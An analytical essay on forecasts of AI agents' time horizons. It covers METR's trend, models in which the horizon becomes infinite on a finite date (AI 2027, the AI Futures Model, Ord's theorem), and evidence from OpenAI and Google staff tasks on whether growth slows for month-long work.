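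Results in mathematics don't clearly show acceleration so far. One commenter noted that Epoch's index of mathematical ability shows no obvious acceleration, except perhaps a jump with GPT-6 Astra. Brown's examples also mix different success rates. The commenter compared roughly 83% at the International Mathematical Olympiad with about 20% on the Millennium problems, and a time horizon measured at a 20% success rate is naturally much longer than one measured at 83%. Companies are also more likely to announce the open problems that AI solves than the ones it fails to solve, and some of the solved problems probably happen to suit AI. Hilton wants an analysis that corrects for all this, partly by counting how many problems of similar difficulty AI attempted.

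### Agents that repair their own mistakes

An agent that can find and fix its errors might become less likely to fail in each additional hour of a task. Ord's formula assumes that this risk is constant. METR tested a more general version, called a Weibull curve, and found that it predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as METR's usual logistic curve:

p = 0.5^((t / T50)^κ)

The symbols t and T50 mean the same as in Ord's formula, which is the case where κ equals 1. If κ is below 1, the risk per hour falls as tasks get longer.

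Each improvement lengthens the horizon more when the risk of failure falls over the course of a task. Halving the accumulated risk of failure at every task length multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/κ), which is two when κ is 1 and four when κ is 0.5. If κ stays at 0.5, the next halving multiplies the horizon by four again, so growth is faster than it would be with constant risk but still exponential. For each doubling to get easier, κ must keep falling as agents improve.

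METR's logistic curve already implies that an agent's hourly risk of failure falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a β of 1, the risk is about 6% per hour on very short tasks, 3% at 16 hours and 1.6% at 48 hours. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially while the curves have had about this shape, so falling risk alone evidently doesn't make growth faster than exponential.

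It is less clear whether the curves are getting flatter. Hilton reran METR's original analysis and found β values between 0.71 and 1.13 for 14 models from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with no obvious decline over time. People had a β of 0.56. When METR compared ways of fitting its newer data, a single slope for all models predicted unseen tasks best. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* found that models' curves were becoming flatter, but the trend was noisy even within OpenAI's models. Occasional failures on trivial tasks, which are unrelated to repairing mistakes, also flatten a strong agent's curve.

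The risk of failure per minute can also fall on longer tasks even if agents don't repair their mistakes. A comment under *A slightly mechanistic theory for exponentially increasing* suggests that longer tasks may contain more repetition or offer more alternative routes to a solution. Agents may also face a fixed risk of misunderstanding the instructions, which a longer task spreads over more hours. If people's recorded times for the shortest tasks are too low, those tasks will seem riskier per minute than they are.

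Hilton offers an explanation based on the hardest part of a task. Imagine drawing random numbers for a task, more of them the longer it is, and random numbers for a model, more of them the stronger it is. The model succeeds if its highest number beats the task's highest:

p = model's draws / (model's draws + task's draws)

If the number of draws for a task is proportional to its human time, this model gives METR's logistic curve with a β of 1. The risk per hour falls as tasks get longer, even though the model includes no way to notice or fix errors. Noise in the human times would flatten the curve somewhat, which could explain why most of Hilton's β values are a little below 1.

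Different causes of failure lead to different long-run behavior. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* distinguishes problems that are hard to figure out from problems that take many steps. METR's eight-hour tasks are both harder and longer than its three-second ones, so the horizon combines the two. More skill could eventually overcome difficulty in tasks of any length. But an agent that occasionally makes a mistake it can't recover from will still fail at a long enough task, unless its risk per hour falls so quickly that the accumulated risk levels off. With the Weibull curve, accumulated risk grows without limit for any κ above zero, so the horizon stays finite.

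### What the faster growth since 2024 shows

*Beyond The Last Horizon* suggests that the faster doubling since 2024 could be early evidence for the skills argument. In a passage the AI Futures Project quotes, Kwa and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that AI companies had begun training models to act as agents by rewarding them for successful outcomes. They thought this would more likely than not raise the growth rate, but said it could be a one-time boost that fades once companies have made the easiest improvements.

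Hilton, too, expects the boost to fade once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets. Companies could scale it up quickly at first because they had spent little on it, but eventually the computing power used for it can grow only about as fast as the rest. A new technique could produce another burst, but the size of one burst is weak evidence of how often bursts occur. Hilton thinks it unreasonable to give a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's data more than about a 5% probability. The AI Futures forecaster mostly agreed about the data and said the project's belief in acceleration came from the conceptual arguments.

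Faster growth in spending can also shorten the doubling time. If growth in effective compute rose from tenfold to 100-fold a year, the doubling time would fall from seven months to 3.5, even if each doubling needed as much effective compute as before. The real change was surely different, but calendar dates alone can't show whether compute grew faster or each doubling got easier. AI's help with research also shortens the doubling time. Hilton thought that help was too small to matter in 2025, though METR has since estimated faster progress at Anthropic.

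The Epoch Capabilities Index shows a similar speedup, but that doesn't establish the cause. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that developers influence which benchmarks exist and what models are good at, so both measures could share the same distortion. Even if the speedup is real, it may not continue. Rein, who leaned toward the four-month line, told AXRP that growth was probably still exponential, but that fitting separate lines to 10 or 15 models was "pretty sketchy."

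The year of data since then does not show which of the two views is right. Hilton advised forecasters to project one year ahead from the past year's trend, then a doubling about every four months. Extending that trend from GPT-5's re-estimated horizon of 3.6 hours in August 2025 gives 33 hours for September 2026. If each doubling had instead taken 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would have reached about 46 hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon is 40 hours, and METR's usual margin of error covers both predictions. A more direct test would plot horizons against effective compute instead of release dates, but AI companies keep most of the necessary figures private.

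## Models in which the horizon becomes infinite on a finite date

To turn the idea that doublings get easier into dates, a forecaster needs a curve. The simplest choice is the geometric series used earlier, with each doubling shorter than the last by the same fraction e. If the first doubling takes D, then n doublings take:

wait = D × (1 − (1 − e)ⁿ) / e

As n grows, (1 − e)ⁿ shrinks toward zero, so infinitely many doublings take a total of D / e. The horizon therefore becomes infinite on a finite date, called the blowup date. If D is 3.6 months and e is 10%, the blowup date would be in September 2029, 36 months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

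Solving for the horizon at time t gives:

horizon = starting horizon × (1 − t / T)^(−k)

Here T is D / e, the time from the start to the blowup date, and k depends only on e. When e is 10%, k is about 6.6, and the horizon grows about 96-fold by halfway to the blowup date, from 40 hours to almost two work years. With a quarter of the time left, the horizon is about 180 work years.

The next table gives the wait from a 40-hour horizon when the next doubling takes 3.6 months.

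| Each doubling shorter by | One work year | 100 work years | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 20 months | 44 months | never |
| 5% | 18 months | 34 months | 72 months |
| 10% | 16 months | 26 months | 36 months |
| 15% | 14 months | 21 months | 24 months |
| 20% | 13 months | 17 months | 18 months |

Lowering e from 10% to 5% postpones the blowup date by three years but the one-year horizon by only two months. The starting horizon affects the first two waits but not the last, which is D / e.

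### The curve in AI 2027

The timelines forecast published with AI 2027 in April 2025 used this curve in 40 to 45% of its simulations. In most of the others the doubling time was constant, and in the remaining 10% each doubling took 10% longer than the one before. The forecast started from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and fixed e at 10%. The first doubling took about 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9, so in most of the simulations that used this curve the horizon became infinite after 25 to 90 months, whatever horizon the forecasters thought a superhuman coder needed.

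In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the forecast. In it, titotal pointed out that someone could leave D and e unchanged, start from a horizon of one nanosecond, require one of a trillion years, and still predict a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The formula gives nonsense after the blowup date. For example, its horizon for 2030 is −2542 − 11372i hours, a complex number, because it raises a negative number to a fractional power. The physicist accepted that such a curve could be a fair approximation over a short period, but found neither data nor a convincing argument for choosing it.

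A Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median could move because more than half of the runs used a constant or lengthening doubling time, and in those runs the starting horizon does affect the arrival date.

The model also fitted the past badly. In addition to shrinking doubling times, it included a research speedup from AI assistance, which rose from a factor of about 1.1 in 2025 to several times that when a superhuman coder arrived. Extrapolated back to 2022, the factor was about 0.6, which would mean that AI tools were slowing researchers down. Both kinds of acceleration imply slower progress in the past, so together they made the curve too flat before 2025 and placed it above METR's earlier measurements.

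Even a good fit to past data would have been weak evidence for a model's forecast. titotal fitted two accelerating three-parameter curves to METR's data, and they were almost indistinguishable up to 2025. By 2030, one curve made the horizon infinite and the other put it at a few months.

### What the forecasters conceded and kept

The forecasters agreed that the poor fit to the past was an error and traced it mostly to a bug. Their code interpolated the research speedup itself, when they had meant to interpolate the gain above 1. Halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, the code gave a speedup of 3.06 instead of the intended 1.87. Fixing the bug moved their median date for a superhuman coder nine months later. The accelerating curve then fitted past horizons much better, but the forecasters attributed much of the improvement to luck, since they had not tested the fit before publishing.

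They also conceded that the chart on AI 2027's website did not come from their model. It showed a simplified curve in which each doubling was supposed to take 15% less time than the one before, but a second bug had distorted the curve.

They replied that critics who lowered the starting horizon should also have lengthened the initial doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should have a much longer doubling time. They argued for shifting the whole curve later instead, so that the doubling time is still 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes. The table compares the two methods, before any research speedup, for a horizon of ten work years, which Eli Lifland estimated a superhuman coder needed.

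| Starting horizon | First doubling | Wait for ten work years | Wait for an infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 4.5 months | 37 months | 45 months |
| 15 milliseconds, same doubling time | 4.5 months | 43 months | 45 months |
| 15 milliseconds, curve moved to the right | 24 months | 232 months | 240 months |

Cutting the starting horizon by a factor of 60,000 delays the blowup by six or seven months with the first method and by more than 16 years with the second. The second result is clearly more sensible, so the reply deals with the nanosecond example. But it doesn't make the blowup date depend on today's measured horizon. METR observes the current doubling time directly, so if GPT-6 Astra's true horizon were 17 hours instead of 40, a forecaster would keep the 3.6-month doubling time and the blowup date would still be September 2029. The forecast depends on e, which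 nobody has measured, and on D, which METR has measured fairly well.

The forecasters still expected acceleration and decided that the original 45% had been too low. They also kept the shape of the curve, with some reservations. Lifland estimated from his own coding experience how hard successive doublings would be, and expected substantial acceleration to begin only with tasks that take weeks to months. The curve accelerates from the first doubling, so by his estimates it rises too fast at short horizons. He tried other formulas but found no equally simple one that matched his estimates better.

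### A growth factor defined on effective compute

The AI Futures Model of December 2025 measures each doubling in effective compute instead of months. If the next doubling takes τ factors of ten of effective compute, the one after takes d × τ, the third d² × τ, and so on, where d is the doubling difficulty growth factor. When d is below 1, all the doublings together take:

total = τ / (1 − d)

AI 2027's 10% corresponds to a d of 0.9. With the new model's default of 0.92, the total required for all remaining doublings is 12.5 times the amount required for the next one.

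The horizon now becomes infinite at a certain level of effective compute, and the date depends on how fast AI companies reach that level. If effective compute keeps growing at the rate that makes the next doubling take 3.6 months, they reach it in 45 months. If it grows at half that rate from the start, they reach it in 90 months. AI that speeds up research brings the date forward. The model can therefore represent faster research separately from easier doublings. The website's chart accounted for faster research crudely, by raising e to 15%.

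The model first converts METR's trend from dates into effective compute, then follows the curve until the horizon reaches the length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder needs. The effective compute at that point becomes the requirement for an Automated Coder. The model would use the point where the horizon becomes infinite only if the forecaster thought that no finite horizon was enough.

### How far the growth factor moves the date

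Even so, METR reports that changing the growth factor alone could move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

If the growth factor is 1, the horizon grows exponentially with effective compute and no longer becomes infinite on a finite date. The Automated Coder then arrives later, by an amount that depends on the model's other settings. Kokotajlo's settings gave 2034, five years later than with his preferred growth factor, or 2030 if he also assumed the recent doubling time of about four months. A reader who set the factor to 1 on the model's website got 2042. If the factor is above 1, each doubling is harder than the last, and the Automated Coder can arrive arbitrarily late.

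The factor matters so much partly because the required horizon can be very long. The table starts from GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon, estimated earlier at eight hours. It shows how many factors of ten of effective compute are needed in total, as a multiple of the number needed for the next doubling.

| Growth factor | One work year | 125 work years | Infinite horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 6.7 |
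| 0.92 | 6.1 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 14.9 | never |
| 1.08 | 10.6 | 26.9 | never |

Raising the factor from 0.92 to 1 adds about 30% to the requirement for a one-year horizon but almost 70% for a 125-year one, which was about Lifland's median threshold for an Automated Coder. In the model, computing power also grows more slowly after about 2030. If the requirement isn't met by then, each further tenfold increase takes longer, so a moderate increase in the requirement can add many years.

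In its 2026 update, AI Futures Project says that disagreement over this parameter "can lead to vastly different predictions". This was one reason it added a forecast based on coding uplift, which assumes that this speedup, minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2 and a doubling time of five months. To reach his threshold of 20, the speedup minus one must grow from 1 to 19, which takes only 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling took 8% less time than the one before, it would take about 19 months. With so few doublings left, the forecast is less sensitive to the shape of the curve than to the current uplift, for which Kokotajlo considered values as low as 1.04.

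### What an infinite horizon would mean

An agent can have an infinite horizon without completing an infinitely long task. On METR's curve, an agent's success rate eventually falls below the required level as tasks get longer, so its horizon is finite. If the success rate levels off above 80%, or rises with task length, no task is long enough to bring it down to 80%, and the 80% horizon is infinite.

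Lifland used a thought experiment to argue that a superintelligent AI would have such a curve. Imagine human coders working 100 times as fast as normal. In the time a normal coder gets for one attempt, they could make 100. If they can recognize a success, and each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, their chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^100

This is above 80% whenever p is at least 1.6%. For coders a million times as fast, a p of 1.6 in a million would be enough.

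The argument works only if p stays above that minimum for tasks of every length. Under Ord's assumption of a constant risk of failure per hour, p falls below it when tasks are long enough. A hundred independent attempts would raise the 80% horizon from 0.32 times a single attempt's 50% horizon to about six times, and a million attempts would raise it to about 19 times. These gains from speed alone are large but finite. An agent that could save its progress and redo only the failed part would do much better, so the outcome depends on whether the agent can find its mistakes before they spoil the rest of the work.

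The constant-risk assumption also gives the simplest example of a blowup. With a failure risk of λ per hour, the 50% horizon is about 0.69 / λ hours. A risk of 4% per hour gives a horizon of 17 hours, and a risk of 0.1% gives one of 690 hours. If the risk fell by 0.1 percentage points every month, it would go from 4% to zero in 40 months, and the horizon would then become infinite without anything else having to be infinite. If the horizon instead grew exponentially, the risk would halve with each doubling and never reach zero.

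Toby Ord makes the same point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures", which becomes infinite when reliability reaches 100%. That is unusual but not physically impossible. Ord uses the physics term "coordinate singularity" for an infinity like this, which comes from the choice of measure and disappears with a different one. For example, the AI Futures Project expects the Epoch Capabilities Index to rise by a constant number of points for each tenfold increase in effective compute, and puts the current rise at 15 points a year. If the horizon became infinite after 45 months, the index would have risen by only about 56 points at that rate.

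An AI with an infinite horizon could therefore be far from superintelligent. In Ord's view, it would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR uses, whatever their length, but might learn slowly from new experience or lack creativity. Other AI systems could also be much better at harder problems of the same kind.

### Ord's theorem about feedback cycles

Ord's main subject is a different route to infinity, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Economists often model this with an equation for the growth of some measure of ability A:

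rate of growth of A = k × A^r

If r is 1, A grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite on a finite date. METR's simpler forecasting model, which has eight parameters to the AI Futures Model's 33 and doesn't use time horizons, stays below this threshold. Within METR's parameter ranges, r for software efficiency is at most about 0.93 once AI has automated most research tasks, if computing power is held constant. AI still automates 99% of AI research by 2032 in the model's median case, so automation can be very fast without A becoming infinite.

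Ord objects that the equation treats feedback as continuous. In reality, an AI has to help design a successor, and a company has to train it, before the successor can help with the next one. He calls the length of one such cycle the generation time. He then proves that A becomes infinite on a finite date only if two conditions hold:

1. The generation times of all future cycles add up to a finite total, which means they must shrink toward zero quickly enough.
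2. A grows without limit over those cycles.

Cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on meet the first condition because they total no more than two years, while the total for cycles of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on grows without limit. If cycles have a minimum length, such as a month, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A stays finite however large the improvements are. Ord thinks such a minimum is very likely, since training and testing a model always take some time.

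The first condition resembles the sum behind D / e, but it adds up generation times rather than doubling times. Suppose every cycle takes three months, and the first doubles A, the second quadruples it, the third multiplies it by eight, and so on. The doubling time falls from three months to one and a half, then to one, and continues toward zero, but A is finite on every date. A shrinking doubling time on METR's chart would therefore be only limited evidence that the horizon will become infinite on a finite date.

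Ord's theorem applies to horizon forecasts to the extent that the acceleration comes from AI speeding up its own development. In that case, a minimum length for each development cycle would prevent the horizon from becoming infinite on a finite date. If each cycle also multiplied ability by the same factor, the doublings would stop getting shorter once the cycles did, and growth would continue exponentially at a faster rate than at the start. The minimum would hardly affect the dates that forecasters care about, such as when the horizon reaches one work month or one work year. If doublings start at 3.6 months and shrink by 10% each until they reach a minimum of one month, they reach it after about 12 doublings, or 26 months. By then a 40-hour horizon has grown to about 80 work years.

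The theorem doesn't rule out an infinite horizon that results from the structure of long tasks. It assumes that each cycle adds a finite amount to A, but the horizon can still become infinite in a single step. This happens if one model's success rate levels off above 80% as tasks get longer and its predecessor's did not. It only requires effective compute to pass a certain finite level, which it can do while growing at an ordinary pace. On the curve that reaches infinity after 36 months, the horizon is about 800,000 work years two and a half months before the blowup date. If companies released a new leading model every two and a half months, the last model before that date would have a horizon of at least that length, and the next model's would be infinite.

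Ord also warns that no finite stretch of data can show whether the horizon will become infinite on a finite date, because that depends on the whole future of the curve. A curve that does become infinite can also be slower over the range that matters than one that never does. Suppose the first doubling takes 3.6 months, the second half as long, the third a third as long, and so on. This horizon never becomes infinite, because the sum of the doubling times grows without limit. But it goes from 40 hours to a work year in about nine months, compared with 16 months on the curve that becomes infinite after 36 months, and it stays ahead of that curve for more than 12,000 doublings.

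## The case that growth slows beyond day-long tasks

Some forecasters expect time horizons to grow more slowly once tasks take people longer than about a day. They argue that much of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best when a program can easily check whether the model succeeded. Month-long projects produce results rarely and after long delays, and experts may disagree about whether a result is any good. Training models to imitate people is also difficult, because few complete records of month-long work exist. Such projects also require an agent to learn on the job and choose among goals, which it can hardly practice on short tasks with fixed instructions.

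If this is right, horizons on real work could be shorter than METR's, grow more slowly, or both. If they are always ten times shorter, they will reach one work month 3.3 doublings later, which is about a year at 3.6 months per doubling. If they double half as often, the gap will widen every year. The data that OpenAI and Google published in late 2026 are good evidence that horizons on real work are shorter, but much weaker evidence that they grow more slowly.

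### How much reinforcement learning explains

Newsroom America credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as when a researcher picks a new direction. The timing is consistent with reinforcement learning driving the gains, since time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, around the time companies started training agents this way.

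But scaling it up did less than some people expected. In August 2025 Greenblatt wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress that year on easily checked programming tasks, perhaps enough to reach an eight-hour horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon almost two doublings shorter. Progress was faster than before, but there was no very large jump.

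A shortage of verifiable tasks would do less to slow progress that comes from sources other than reinforcement learning. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd listed four drivers of progress: pretraining, reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and better software around the model. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that all four have kept working. Before 2024, companies did little reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks, yet horizons still doubled about every seven months. If this training stopped helping on longer tasks, growth seems more likely to return to roughly that pace than to stall.

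### Rare, late and ambiguous feedback

An agent gets 167 results to learn from by attempting 167 one-hour tasks, but only one from a month-long task that represents the same 167 hours of human work. If the result is only success or failure, it carries at most one bit of information, and less if the outcome is predictable. For an agent that succeeds 1% of the time, each result carries about 0.08 bits on average.

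Longer tasks also slow training, because each round of attempts has to finish before the model can be updated. If an agent works ten times as fast as a person, a one-hour task takes it six minutes, and a task that takes a person a month of full-time work takes it almost 17 hours. In three months, a developer could run about 21,600 successive rounds of the one-hour tasks, but only about 130 of the month-long ones. Extra computers would allow more attempts in each round, but not more rounds.

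Neither problem necessarily slows the trend. Hilton's case for exponential growth already assumes that longer tasks take proportionally more resources to train on. Growth would slow only if the resources needed for feedback rose faster than task length.

Developers can also train on tasks just beyond the current horizon, where success isn't rare. On METR's curve with a β of 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at 19% of month-long tasks and 2% of year-long ones. But agents usually get the same result each time they repeat a task, so many of the month-long tasks would yield no successes even after repeated attempts. When every attempt at a task fails, training on the final score alone has no success to reinforce, so developers need to give partial credit, such as a score for each test the program passes.

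Partial credit is harder to give for a research plan than for a program with a detailed specification. A plan may take months to prove right, and a good one can fail through bad luck. Paying experts to grade the work is slow, and AI graders would already need good judgment. METR found models worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Ambiguity therefore seems a more serious obstacle than length, and more computation would not remove it.

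### Few records of month-long work

A 40-year career contains 80,000 working hours, enough for 80,000 one-hour tasks but only about 480 month-long ones. People also seldom write down everything they did in a month. The public history of a software project records each change to the code, but usually not the failed experiments or the reasons for changing plans.

A company could pay people to make such records. At $100 an hour, a month's work costs $16,700, so 10,000 recorded months would cost $167 million and keep about 830 people busy for a year. The largest AI developers could afford that, though nobody knows whether 10,000 examples would be enough.

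Work inside the companies also produces records. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. When a researcher corrects an agent, the session also records what went wrong and what the researcher wanted instead. Many short sessions aren't equivalent to a record of one long project, but the shortage of data seems more likely to add expense than to prevent progress.

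### Learning on the job and choosing goals

OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, using Epoch AI's classification, which runs from deciding what to work on to communicating the results. Output grew in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the total. People still set the research priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

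This fits the claim that agents are poor at choosing goals but doesn't prove it. OpenAI counted tokens, the units of text a model produces, and making a decision takes far fewer tokens than writing a program. Researchers may also make decisions themselves because they are responsible for the outcome.

However, agents can evidently learn some company-specific knowledge on the job when they have access to the systems. OpenAI describes its agents as excelling at troubleshooting internal research infrastructure, which a model can't know well from public training data. Several teams had held office hours to help researchers with such problems, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. These are anecdotes, and finding the cause of a fault is a much smaller job than running a project. Retaining the knowledge for a month also depends on memory, which is a separate problem.

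### What OpenAI and Google found on staff tasks

The tasks that OpenAI's researchers give to coding agents provide a test that doesn't depend on a theory of training. OpenAI's September analysis counts anyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. It defines a task's length as the estimated time a human would need. An AI classifier judged whether the agent succeeded, and OpenAI left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. That probably removed some of the most ambiguous work, so even these figures lean toward tasks with a clear result.

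Tasks counted as successes in September could include human help. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had involved at least one intervention. OpenAI still judged that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can evidently contribute to work much longer than it can handle alone, provided someone corrects it along the way.

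In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), its second post titled *Research acceleration*, updated the method. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without intervention in March and October. Fitting METR's curve to these shares for the two groups of tasks, placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoint of each range), gives a rough horizon for each month.

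| OpenAI staff tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | – |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | – |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The October horizon at 50% success is about one-eighteenth of the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. If OpenAI's estimates of human times describe its own researchers, who know the code, unlike METR's contractors, this difference could explain most or even all of the gap at 50%, but it can't explain all of the larger gap at 80%.

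Success also varied widely by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run and serve models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the agents as stumbling on core software engineering. A simple division between verifiable and open-ended work does not easily explain this gap, because a company can test whether serving code runs correctly and how fast it is. The coding tasks may have been longer or required more knowledge of OpenAI's systems, and either would lower success even if the results were easy to check.

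In October, Google published data on its staff's tasks with its model Gemini 4 Argon. From these data, Naam estimates an 80% horizon even shorter than OpenAI's. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research, with humans still involved, but that research as a whole has not sped up significantly.

Agents with short horizons can still be useful. In a hypothetical survey at OpenAI, the median researcher would have given up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. A researcher can check an agent's work and redo the failures, so an agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save a lot of time.

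### Naam's comparison and the objections to it

Naam argues from these data that charts like METR's badly mislead people about the current abilities of AI and their future growth. Horizons converted from the Epoch index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios rise to 133 and 177 with the best model available on 1 September. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than an extrapolation of METR's trend implies.

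One of the three objections Naam's addendum addresses is that the capability index may be a poor way to estimate a horizon. The index does seem to exaggerate the gap. GPT-6 Astra's 80% horizon on METR's tasks is probably about eight hours, and using that instead of Naam's 26.7 hours lowers the ratios of 133 and 177 to about 40 and 53. Even with this correction, agents do far worse on staff tasks than on METR's.

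Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data because the company hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) doesn't fill the gap, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Newsroom America, METR concluded that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR and Anthropic's own researchers were quite uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

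The ratios of 33 and 41 compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves, so even a large lead for Anthropic would not change them. The gap would be smaller if Anthropic's models did much better on real work than their benchmark scores suggest, but closing a 33-fold gap would take an advantage of five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. That seems unlikely, because the two companies' best models have had similar scores on Epoch's index, and Anthropic's also failed to meet Epoch's standard for its own employees.

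The third objection is that some staff tasks may be impossible. Someone may ask an agent to find a bug that doesn't exist, or to use a system it has no access to. If a tenth of the tasks in each group were impossible, the October figures would imply a 50% horizon of 3.0 hours on the rest instead of 2.2, and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. If a fifth of all tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed at only 80%, and no real agent would have an 80% horizon. Naam's measure is therefore much more sensitive to this problem than a 50% horizon. Impossible tasks could also make growth look slower, because agents' success rates have less room to rise as they approach the ceiling.

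### Whether growth on staff tasks is slower

At 80% success, OpenAI's figures for March and October imply that time horizons grew very slowly, in line with what Naam found for June to October. At 50% success, they imply a doubling every five months, which is slower than METR's 3.6 months but faster than the old seven-month trend.

The two results differ because the fitted curve became flatter. Success fell more steeply between the two groups of tasks in March (β was about 1) than in October (about 0.66). A flatter curve puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% one. If β had been 0.8 in both months, the same success rates would imply both horizons doubled every 3 to 3.7 months, which is METR's pace.

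The 50% estimate is more trustworthy than the 80% estimate because, in October, it falls within the range of task lengths used to calculate it. The 80% estimate extrapolates the curve to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the lower group. Agents may really have become better at hard tasks without becoming more reliable on easy ones, as the occasional failures on trivial tasks in METR's data also suggest. But two success rates in each of two months are too few to establish this.

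Researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave to agents, as OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes. The success rates would understate progress if researchers gave agents harder problems of the same length as the agents improved, and would overstate it if researchers learned which problems suited agents and chose those. According to OpenAI's September post, researchers were increasingly delegating higher-level and longer tasks, which makes an understatement somewhat more likely.

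The next table shows how much the dates depend on whether horizons on staff tasks are only shorter or also grow more slowly. The dates for staff tasks start from October 2026.

| Horizon used | Starting horizon | Doubling time | Work month | Work year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR's tasks, 50% | 40 hours | 3.6 months | April 2027 | May 2028 |
| OpenAI's staff tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours | 3.6 months | August 2028 | September 2029 |
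| OpenAI's staff tasks, 50% | 2.2 hours | 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |
| OpenAI's staff tasks, 80% | 16 minutes | 3.6 months | July 2029 | August 2030 |
| OpenAI's staff tasks, 80% | 16 minutes | 19 months | about 2041 | about 2047 |

At METR's pace, the shorter horizon on staff tasks delays the one-month mark by about 16 months at 50% success. Even the 80% horizon reaches one month in 2029. The date moves into the 2040s only with the 19-month doubling time, which is the least certain number in the table.

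Time horizons also differ widely across other kinds of work. METR estimates that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive images poorly. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a lag of 19 to 24 months. Yet METR's comparison of domains found none in which growth was slowing, even where horizons were much shorter.

### The gap between verifiable and open-ended work

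In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They object that most evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily checked results. Their project, CRUX, tests agents on open-ended research instead. In its first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers frontier agents produced.

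The rejections are good evidence that agents couldn't yet do open-ended research to a professional standard. They don't show that the gap is growing, because that would take at least two measurements. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the evaluations with better models. A rejection could also hide a lot of progress, because almost-good-enough papers and hopeless ones are both rejected. METR's ratings of evaluation design, which are slightly finer-grained, did show improvement within a year.

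Between March and the autumn, the best 50% horizon on METR's tasks rose from 12 hours to 40, while the one implied by OpenAI's staff tasks rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours. The difference grew from 11 hours to 38, but the ratio rose only from 14 to 18, well within the error of either measurement. The ratio is what matters for a forecast of month-long tasks, because if two horizons have the same doubling time, the lower one reaches any given length after the same delay, even as the difference in hours keeps growing.

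Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously. Their main claim is that people and organizations will change more slowly than the technology, which will limit how fast it affects society. Someone could accept all of that and still expect METR's horizon to reach a work month in 2027. The disagreement would then be about how soon a one-month horizon leads to transformative AI.

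### The record of predicted slowdowns

METR's data show no slowdown for tasks up to about a work week long. This counts against the idea that longer tasks are hard to train on simply because feedback is rare and late. A 40-hour task gives feedback an eighth as often as a five-hour one, yet the best agents' time horizon rose from five hours to 40 between November 2025 and September 2026. Even if the true horizon were only 17 hours, it would be longer than a working day.

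The slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027 has not appeared so far. The latest doubling time is still about 3.6 months, the figure the essay started from, though the prediction has another year to come true. Time horizons have already exceeded the ceiling that Ge and colleagues fitted.

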